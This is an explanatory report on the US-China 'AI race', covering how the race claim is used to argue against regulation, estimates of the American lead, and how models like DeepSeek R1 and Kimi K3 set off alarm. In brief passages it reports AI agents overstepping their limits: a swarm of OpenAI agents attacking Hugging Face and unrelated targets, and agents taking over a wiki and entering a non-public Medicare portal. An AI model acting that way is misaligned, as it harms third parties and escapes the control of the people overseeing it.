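# How concern about an AI race with China rises and fades, and what national-security framing does to AI policy

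## The idea of an AI race with China

Since about 2016, American politicians, executives and officials have described artificial intelligence as a race with China that the United States must win. They have used this idea to justify very different policies, including more military spending, faster permits for power plants and data centers, limits on selling computer chips to China, and fewer rules for companies that build AI. Concern about the race has risen and fallen since then, and strong Chinese models have triggered some of the increases. In early 2026, one congressman complained that talk of the race had become commonplace.

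People use "the AI race" loosely to refer to a claim, an argument and a kind of alarm. The *race claim* is that one's country is competing with a rival state for the lead in a technology and must win. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made it in January 2026 when he said that the United States "is in an AI arms race with China". The *race argument* is the inference from that claim to a policy, most often that the government must avoid regulation or must restrict exports. Guthrie also had a policy in mind, since he was speaking at a committee session on a bill to let the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries of critical minerals, which are part of the chip supply chain, as Roll Call reported in *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. *Race alarm* is public and political concern about losing. David Sacks,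 an adviser to President Trump, expressed it when a Chinese company released a strong model in July 2026, saying "This is how you lose the AI race," according to the news agency ANI in *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026).

### The race claim since 2016

- **November 2016:** Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the first congressional hearing devoted to AI and warned that ceding leadership to China, Russia and others could have "implications for national security", according to the text that the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz published as *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.
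- **July 2017:** China's State Council issued a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the English of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).
- **March 2021:** The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member panel that Congress had set up, published its final report, and its leaders, Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, wrote that "we must win the AI competition".
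- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture its own, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump took office and revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race claim.
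- **July 2025:** The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance".
- **July 2026:** Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, unveiled Kimi K3, a model that appeared to be catching up with the best American ones, as O'Brien reported in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (2026).
- **May to November 2026:** Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, with a fourth meeting expected in Miami in December, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

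The tone changed considerably over the decade. Cruz still called the United States "the preeminent leader" in AI and warned only that this "could soon change". Five years later, Schmidt and Work described China as a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. By 2025, the administration's AI strategy opened with the race claim. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, had written by 2023 that race talk had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an institutional position shared by people in government, the military and industry. They wrote that these people had come to see AI companies as strategic national assets as well as businesses.

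Seeing companies that way is a case of *security framing*, which means presenting an issue as a threat to the nation's safety rather than as an ordinary matter of economics, rights or consumer protection. Security framing and the race claim usually appear together, but a person can accept one without the other. For example, when Commerce officials announced the chip controls of October 2022, they wrote mainly about weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. One official did mention China's ambition to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but most of their case did not depend on whether anyone was racing.

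### Who is racing, and for what

A race needs contestants and a finish line, and people who use the word disagree about both.

The contestants are both governments and companies. In the United States, private firms do most of the building with private money, and they compete with each other as well as with China. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, made this point in the institution's podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), in which he and the former White House official R. David Edelman both rejected “race” as a description of what the two countries are doing. State planning plays a larger part in China, but companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba make the models there too.

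As for the finish line, there are at least four candidates.

One is to have the best models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and on this view a country leads if its companies make the frontier models. The lead is hard to measure. Edelman said in June 2026 that American labs were ahead by three months, six months or 18 months, depending on whom one asked. Comparison is also hard because the two countries' companies often release different kinds of product. The leading American labs mostly sell access to closed models, which run under the company's control. Many Chinese firms publish *open-weight* models, giving away the trained model's internal numbers so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Edelman compared a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. Moonshot described Kimi K3 as the largest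 open-weight model in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Such a model can trail the best closed model and still win customers because it is cheap.

The race could also be for military advantage. Schmidt and Work feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future wars, and wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025. This kind of race depends on how fast armed forces put the technology to use, so a country could make the best models and still lose.

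Winning the race can also mean worldwide adoption. Sacks has defined winning as a state in which "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. The AI Action Plan similarly states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Edelman cited 5G mobile networks as a cautionary example of this kind of race. The United States built out 5G at home, but its security officials still worried that the country relied on hardware made elsewhere.

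The last candidate is AI that matches or surpasses people. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any cognitive task a human can; superintelligence would exceed human abilities. Some people in Washington and Silicon Valley came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give the first country to have it lasting dominance over the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". In the same year Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described a strategy in which a coalition of democracies would build quickly while denying rivals the chips they needed. This is the only one of the four versions with something like a real finish line, but Edelman doubted that anyone would notice crossing it and thought one could argue that a form of AGI already existed.

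The view of what the prize is can reverse the policy, most clearly on chip sales. If the prize is AGI or military power, every advanced chip sold to China helps the rival, and the government should block the sale. If the prize is adoption, a Chinese company that builds on American chips is a customer gained, and blocking the sale pushes China to make its own. The Biden administration mostly took the first view, while Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia have argued for the second. Both sides firmly claim that there is a race. The prize also affects the case for safety rules, since delaying a new model by a few months looks like a serious setback in a sprint to AGI but a much smaller one in a long effort to put AI into factories and hospitals.

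China may not be running the same race. Transformer reported that the country's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has only a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously and want it in manufacturing, medicine, schools and government services. This is decent evidence against a Chinese state dash for AGI, but weaker evidence against competition as such. In the 2017 plan the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and told officials to seize the initiative. Edelman thought Americans overused the race idea, but he also thought competition was more deeply built into Chinese policy than into American policy. Official aims can also change. In September 2026 the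 White House announced that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

### From the claim to a policy

The claim that the United States is in an AI race with China does not specify what the prize is, so it cannot determine what to do, and members of Congress have used it to support very different policies. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, used it to argue for more coal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used it to argue for his bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that politicians used the story "to unlock" other policies, each of which should be judged on its merits.

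*Preemption*, one of the policies on Khawam's list, means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. If Congress preempted state AI laws, companies would no longer have to follow California's or New York's AI rules, even if Congress didn't replace them. *Export controls*, also on the list, are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or knowledge abroad. Under the 2022 rules, the Commerce Department controlled some foreign-made products as well as American ones, and Americans needed a license to help certain Chinese plants make chips.

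Preemption usually removes obligations from AI companies, while export controls add restrictions, so whether race talk "works" depends on what it is supposed to produce. Here the test is a *regulatory outcome*, meaning a binding change in what developers must or may do. A law requiring companies to test a model before release would count, as would the repeal of such a law, but spending, speeches and new agencies do not. This excludes much of what the National Security Commission asked for in 2021, including $40 billion for AI research and a new Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. The race claim may have helped some of these policies along, but they do not change developers' legal duties.

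### What it means for the concern to fade

People who say worry about the race is fading could mean any of three things. The public may be paying less attention to the race, which would show up in news coverage, online searches and polls. Politicians and companies may be citing it less often to justify what they want, which would show up in speeches, hearings and lobbying documents. Or it may have less influence on government decisions.

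How much the idea of a race influences decisions matters most and is the hardest to observe, because it depends on what a government would have done if nobody had mentioned China. A politician who already dislikes regulation loses nothing by citing the race, so the citation is weak evidence of what caused the vote. Edelman suspected that this happens a lot. He called the race, in the American case, "a rationalization of policy" that comes after the fact, but allowed that some people on both sides sincerely believe in it.

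In January 2026, the race claim was common in Congress. Guthrie made it at his committee's session, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee put "Winning the AI Arms Race" in the title of a hearing. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, was already worried that the phrase had become so common that people repeated it without having a strategy. Meanwhile, the administration was allowing exports of certain less advanced AI chips to China. Meeks complained that it was using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". If Meeks was right, the race claim was at or near its peak as a stated reason for policy while losing influence over one of the decisions where it should have mattered most.

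Meeks was an opposition politician making a case, and Sacks could reply that selling the chips was the way to win the race. The two meant different things by winning it. But a researcher who only counted speeches would have missed the change in chip policy.

Words can also be friendlier than the measures that accompany them. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 for a warm summit with Xi, against the background of a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). At a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that as long as they were in charge "we are never going to have a problem". A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the same day, according to AsiaOne's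 *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

Concern about an AI race was prominent again by then. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called in September for AI development to slow down, but Forlini reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) that neither president was interested. In November, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy, the administration began closing loopholes in the chip restrictions and considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. A House committee report urged limits on investment in China's aerospace sector, and a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. AsiaOne reported growing pressure among lawmakers of both parties for a harder line.

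## The argument that regulation would hand the lead to China

Members of Congress and people in the AI industry often cite a race with China as a reason not to regulate AI. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in May 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation," not to impose European-style rules on developers. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States paused AI for safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), quote both men in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, which rejects the idea of a race.

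Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. China is pursuing the same prize as the United States.
2. Regulation slows the leader appreciably.
3. A lead lasts long enough to matter.
4. Losing the lead would cost more than the harm that the regulation prevents.

If all four premises are true, the United States should not regulate AI companies, or at least not before China does. But they have to be true of the same rule and the same race. Evidence that China wants to sell cheap models worldwide, for example, supports the first premise only for a race to sell models.

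The legal scholar Gilad Abiri tests a similar list in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the doctrine that an extra month of speed always does more for national security than oversight could do by removing risks. He argues that it rests on three assumptions. "Durable lead" is the assumption that a burst of unregulated speed can become a lasting gap (the third premise above). The confusingly named "low drag" is the assumption that rules cost enough speed to matter (the second premise). "Net strategic benefit" is the assumption that being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away (the fourth premise). Abiri thinks all three are false. He says less about the first premise because he grants, for the sake of argument, that there is a race.

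### What China is after

The case that China is in the same race starts with the competitive language of its 2017 plan. Abiri also reports that Chinese officials endorse general principles of responsible AI but warn against any international framework that might contain China's progress. China's official press tracks the gap with the United States. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

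This is good evidence that Chinese officials want strong models and don't want foreigners to limit them, but poor evidence that they are trying to be first to superhuman AI.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander described a different Chinese plan, which some observers call "fast follow". China works to catch up in chipmaking, which it expects to take about ten years. Until then it accepts models one or two years behind the American ones, and uses smuggled chips and copied techniques to stop the gap from growing. It hopes to win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States does. Alexander infers that leaders who believed in superintelligence would be less relaxed about this lag, since the country that got there first could make the other's robots and drones irrelevant. His account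 comes mostly from personal conversations, which are weak evidence of a government's strategy, but it fits the near-absence of AGI from the AI+ Initiative and the latest Five-Year Plan.

More recently, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That could change. The two governments have agreed to talk about superintelligence, so Chinese officials now treat it as a serious subject, and a government can change its aims faster than a rival can rebuild a lead. Chinese companies may also aim higher than the state does. Alexander names Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, as an exception to the general Chinese lack of interest.

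So the first premise looks well supported if the race is to adopt AI across the economy, and much less so if it is to build superhuman AI. This matters for the second premise, because the rules that slow adoption differ from those that slow the development of frontier models.

### What a rule costs in speed

People who argue about whether regulation would hand the lead to China rarely estimate the size of the effect, but Alexander did. He started from particular bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out how their models should behave, protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and tell the government if it could.

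Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests, and Alexander estimated their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI labs told him the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested raising the estimate tenfold, to 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the demands he expected next, outside audits and chips that report their location.

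Alexander then compared this 1 to 2 percent with the American advantage in *compute*, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, which was about tenfold over China at the time. With the rules in place, a country that could have trained a model ten times larger than its rival's best could still train one about 9.8 times larger. He equated the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so on a logarithmic scale, the drop from 10 to 9.8 would shorten the lead by less than a week.

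The inputs are rough, since one is a guess about a future budget and another is the impression of unnamed lab employees. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, the same calculation would give a loss of only five to ten weeks.

Other rules could set the United States back more, as Alexander himself says. Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, required schools, hospitals, employers and others that use AI in decisions about people to assess their systems every year for discrimination, notify everyone affected and offer an appeal. Such duties fall on many small users rather than on a few rich developers, and some of those users might decide not to adopt AI at all. That loss is hard to express as a share of compute. If China hopes to win on adoption, this kind of American law would help it most.

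Abiri makes the bolder claim that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation. He points out that Britain's financial regulator let companies try new products in a supervised "sandbox", which cut the time to authorization by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress funded and reorganised the process. IBM reported that data standards shortened its clearance of outside data by 58 percent. But the sandbox and the drug reviews were faster than earlier versions of the same regulation, not faster than having no regulation, and IBM was describing its own program. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and that small banks bore a disproportionate share. The evidence shows that better design can greatly reduce the burden of a rule, but not that it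 can remove the burden entirely.

Since 2023, China has required its developers to pass security assessments and content reviews before offering generative AI to the public. Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators finished one of these checks, although most leading Chinese models later got through within weeks. These rules are a decent answer to David Sacks, who said of American AI rules that China would "obviously not" bind itself in the same way. But Baidu's wait also supports the argument against regulation, because it shows that a clumsy approval step can delay a company by six months.

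### Slowing down on purpose

Alexander was writing about laws that were not meant to slow anyone down. The debate changed in September 2026, when Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should deliberately improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other targets unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

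Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments' help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose to halt training, but he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on safety.

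Amodei also believes there is a race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In a follow-up two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wanted the US to keep its export controls while it negotiated with China. He therefore accepts all four premises in some form, but unlike Cruz and Vance, he thinks the country can give up some of its lead.

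Others think the United States should give up none of its lead. President Trump responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown with the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with the president. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a more suspicious objection, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. That is a good reason not to let companies set the terms of a slowdown, but it has no bearing on how much of its lead the country would lose.

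Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much delay some particular rules would cause. In his second essay Amodei suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in his group's model this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Putting off one large training run by six weeks would add only two or three days of delay. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, from a model of events that have not happened, so the ranking of the rules is probably more reliable than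 the exact delays. The waiting period is meant to slow development, and it would clearly do so far more than Alexander's disclosure rules.

It is also possible that going slower would cause no overall delay. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace could be as fast overall as a sprint if it prevented such setbacks. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one company's bad year.

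### How large the lead is

How much slowing the United States can afford depends on how far ahead it is, and the published estimates do not agree.

The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI separately found that open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the strong open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a rough hint that the gap between the countries has been relatively short lately, but it does not measure that gap directly.

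The gap between American and Chinese AI looks tiny in test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found it had fallen from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. These figures can't all be on the same scale, since the "record low" in June was more than twice the Stanford figure reported in April. A small gap in scores also doesn't mean that China is only a short time behind.

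By late November, however, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure the gap. Scores jump when companies release new models, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as the newest Chinese one. An analyst can count back to the American model that scored just above it or the one just below, which gives different answers, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results and measure the distance between the curves. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers the curves in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

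Compute gives a much larger lead than any of this. Parrack put the American advantage in October 2026 at about nine to one, and argued that it was worth more than a few months of better research. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more of those systems. He estimated that a leading American lab had about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. If he is right, the United States could lose its lead and then pull ahead again. He also considered that this might not happen if China pooled its companies' chips while American firms kept theirs separate, or if the export controls failed.

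Alexander thinks loosening chip export controls threatens the American lead more than safety rules do. Citing projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, he wrote that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington approved the large chip sales then under discussion. A safety law that reduces the ratio from 10 to 9.8 matters little by comparison. Sacks has opposed safety rules while supporting chip sales, which is consistent only if winning means worldwide adoption, as he defines it.

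### How much of the lead a slowdown would use up

A simple illustrative calculation shows which quantities matter. Suppose that a rule slows the leader by a fraction *s* for *T* months. The leader then loses *sT* months of progress. If the follower depends partly on copying the leader, it slows down as well, by *k* times *s*, where *k* is 0 for a follower that needs no help and 1 for one that can only copy. The lead shrinks by

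*sT*(1 − *k*).

Take a lead of six months, close to Epoch AI's average, and a rule that lasts two years:

| Slowdown of the leader (*s*) | Dependence on copying (*k*) | Lead lost after 24 months | Lead remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0 | 0.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 20 percent | 0 | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 percent | 0.5 | 0.2 months | 5.8 months |
| 20 percent | 0.5 | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |

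If the follower copies nothing, it would need 25 years to close the gap if regulation slows the leader by 2 percent, and two and a half years if the slowdown is 20 percent. So it makes little sense to debate whether regulation would lose the race without specifying which regulation. The rules in SB 53 would slow the leader by 2 percent or less, while a cap on the compute that companies may use for research could easily slow it by 20 percent.

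The starting lead matters just as much. If it were only three months, a 20 percent slowdown with no copying would put China ahead in 15 months.

Nobody has measured *k*, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States (smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research). They argue that the size of today's gap matters less than how large it would be if American companies slowed down. The part derived from the United States seems substantial. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through more than 16 million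 exchanges on roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Treating *k* as constant is a simplification, however, because a follower six months behind still has six months of American advances to copy and might not slow down at first. If the United States stopped distillation and smuggling, *k* would fall. The lead would then probably grow, but each month of slowing would use up more of it.

The formula also shows a difficulty in Amodei's position. He wants an extra year or two but would slow down by no more than the lead. If the lead is six months and China does not depend on copying, American companies can give up only six months of progress. To give up a full year without falling behind, they would need *k* to be at least 0.5, or a one-year lead. He needs China to slow down too, whether because of an agreement, tighter export controls or having less to copy.

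### Whether a lead lasts

Critics of the race argument have focused on the third premise. Abiri cites a public ranking in which users vote on models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although American companies had far more compute and more than ten times as much private investment. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication and researchers who change jobs. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 for $6 million, while American companies had spent around $100 million on similar ones. But Abiri adds that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher, and Alexander denies that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones.

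Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that when a leader speeds up, its rivals do too. Their best example is o1, released in September 2024 as the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques. If American advances spread to rivals, Chinese advances should too, which makes losing first place less frightening than Vance suggests.

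Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the West has kept its lead in some technologies for decades, including stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill, which a rival cannot download. AI models spread more easily than the chips they run on, which is another reason to think the compute advantage will outlast any advantage in models.

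Critics of this argument tend to overlook that, on Epoch AI's measure, no Chinese model reached the frontier, even though China caught up with each American model within months. A short lead can last for years if the leader keeps advancing. Opponents of any slowdown could reasonably argue that a modest delay would lose such a lead.

They also have a theory of how a short lead could become permanent. If AI systems improve themselves, a country that starts six months early might be much further ahead by the time its rival starts. In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson called this a potential case for a durable lead but doubted it. They argued that the gains would have to keep compounding, whereas technologies usually show diminishing returns, and that progress would eventually depend on chips, industry and electricity, where China may have advantages of its own. Amodei reported in September that AI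 was speeding up its own development, which weakens part of their case. But a lead would become permanent only if the leader accelerated more than the follower, and the scores reported in June and October showed the gap narrowing. Those scores cover only released models, so they could miss a growing lead among unreleased ones.

### What losing the lead would cost

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the fourth premise plainly when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Alignment* means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Amodei worries much more about alignment, but he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He thinks Chinese projects would take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went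 wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard objects that Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a better model and military domination. Drones require minerals, factories, energy, trained units and transport, and a high benchmark score provides none of these. He accepts that some gaps would be serious. It would be a strategic disaster, for example, if China could use AI to break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. But the danger would come from that particular gap, which a general ranking of models would not reveal.

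Even a very large lead might not be decisive between nuclear powers. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so AI-directed attacks might fail to disable them. Both they and Rendall and colleagues also worry that a country might attack while it still could if it believed its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it. On this view, a big American lead has its own dangers, which the race argument omits.

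The other half of the comparison is the harm that regulation prevents. Abiri divides this harm by when it would arrive: cyberattacks and large-scale disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, divides it more usefully by whether it is domestic or shared. The United States did not need to wait for China before passing the Clean Air Act, because dirty air from American power plants harms Americans whatever China does. Similarly, American laws on fraud, libel and antitrust already apply to AI companies, and it would be odd to suspend them until Beijing adopted similar ones. China's inaction would also have little bearing on whether a new regulator to protect Americans' property and computer systems was a good idea.

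The hard cases are harms that would reach Americans from any country, as those from greenhouse gases do. Even in these cases, Sunstein rejects waiting for China to act, because cutting American emissions helps Americans somewhat even if no other country cuts its own. He adds that a rule against AI-enabled cyberattacks could backfire if it also held back AI that defends against them.

One reader, Matt Reardon, replied that the comparison with climate change fails. Each ton of carbon adds a little harm, but many people in the AI debate expect a threshold beyond which the winner takes everything, and a small chance that the same work ends in disaster for everyone. He argued that the rules in dispute are the ones that would guard against that disaster, and that they restrict the work the race is about. This is a fair objection to using Sunstein's argument to support a slowdown, but it does not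 apply to his point about ordinary rules.

Loss of control is also only partly a shared harm. If American companies are ahead, they are the most likely to cause the first serious accident. According to Parrack, OpenAI's agents have already taken over a German software wiki and gotten into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. An American rule could reduce such incidents without help from Beijing, but it could not stop a Chinese lab from building a dangerous system later.

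That limits the case for acting alone, but how much depends on how long it would take to make very powerful AI safe. Lifland thinks it would take many years, far longer than any estimate of the American lead, so slowing down only as much as the lead allows would not be enough. He would have American companies pause their AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they were serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing.

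## What sets off race alarm and who spreads it

China's progress in AI has been fairly steady, but American alarm about it comes in bursts. Two kinds of event tend to set off the alarm. One is a visible Chinese achievement, such as a strong new model. The other is a US proposal to regulate AI or slow it down, which can cause alarm even without any news from China.

### Chinese models as focusing events

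DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as Liu and Widder (2026) recount in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. No company had ever lost so much in a day on the US stock market, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Investors feared that more efficient models would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. That fear is different from the fear of losing to China, because cheaper AI development would help American developers too.

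In Washington, though, people took R1 as a sign that the United States was falling behind. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 (ChinaFile, *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*). Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, repeated the comparison on the Senate floor within days.

Policy demands followed just as quickly, and they varied. David Sacks said R1 proved Trump right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks claimed had "hamstrung" American companies. But Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision already made. Dario Amodei used R1 to argue for export controls. OpenAI accused Chinese companies of trying to distill American models and called for closer work with the US government, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese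 state broadcaster that dismisses such charges as a "threat narrative". In February Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*).

The political scientist Thomas Birkland has a theory of why some events have this effect and most do not. In *After Disaster* (1997), he studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a *focusing event* as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests worse harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The last condition matters because officials then have no time to deal with the problem quietly.

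R1 fits the definition well. It was sudden for most people, though not for specialists. Stanford HAI notes that keen analysts had been following DeepSeek, while most people in the wider American debate did not expect its success. The market crash then brought everyone the same news on the same day, including news of a very large financial loss.

Chinese researchers unveiled the Darwin Monkey in August 2025 as the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, also published on its website, cited it as a sign that the United States could lose to China. But it caused far less alarm than DeepSeek's R1. Unlike R1, it did not wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off an American company's market value, and ordinary people could not download and try it.

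In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had an effect similar to R1's. It reached the top of coding leaderboards within a day, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot said that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall (Gizmodo, *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). The gap had narrowed faster than people expected, and that was enough to cause alarm even though the United States was still ahead. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, "to the surprise of many in Washington".

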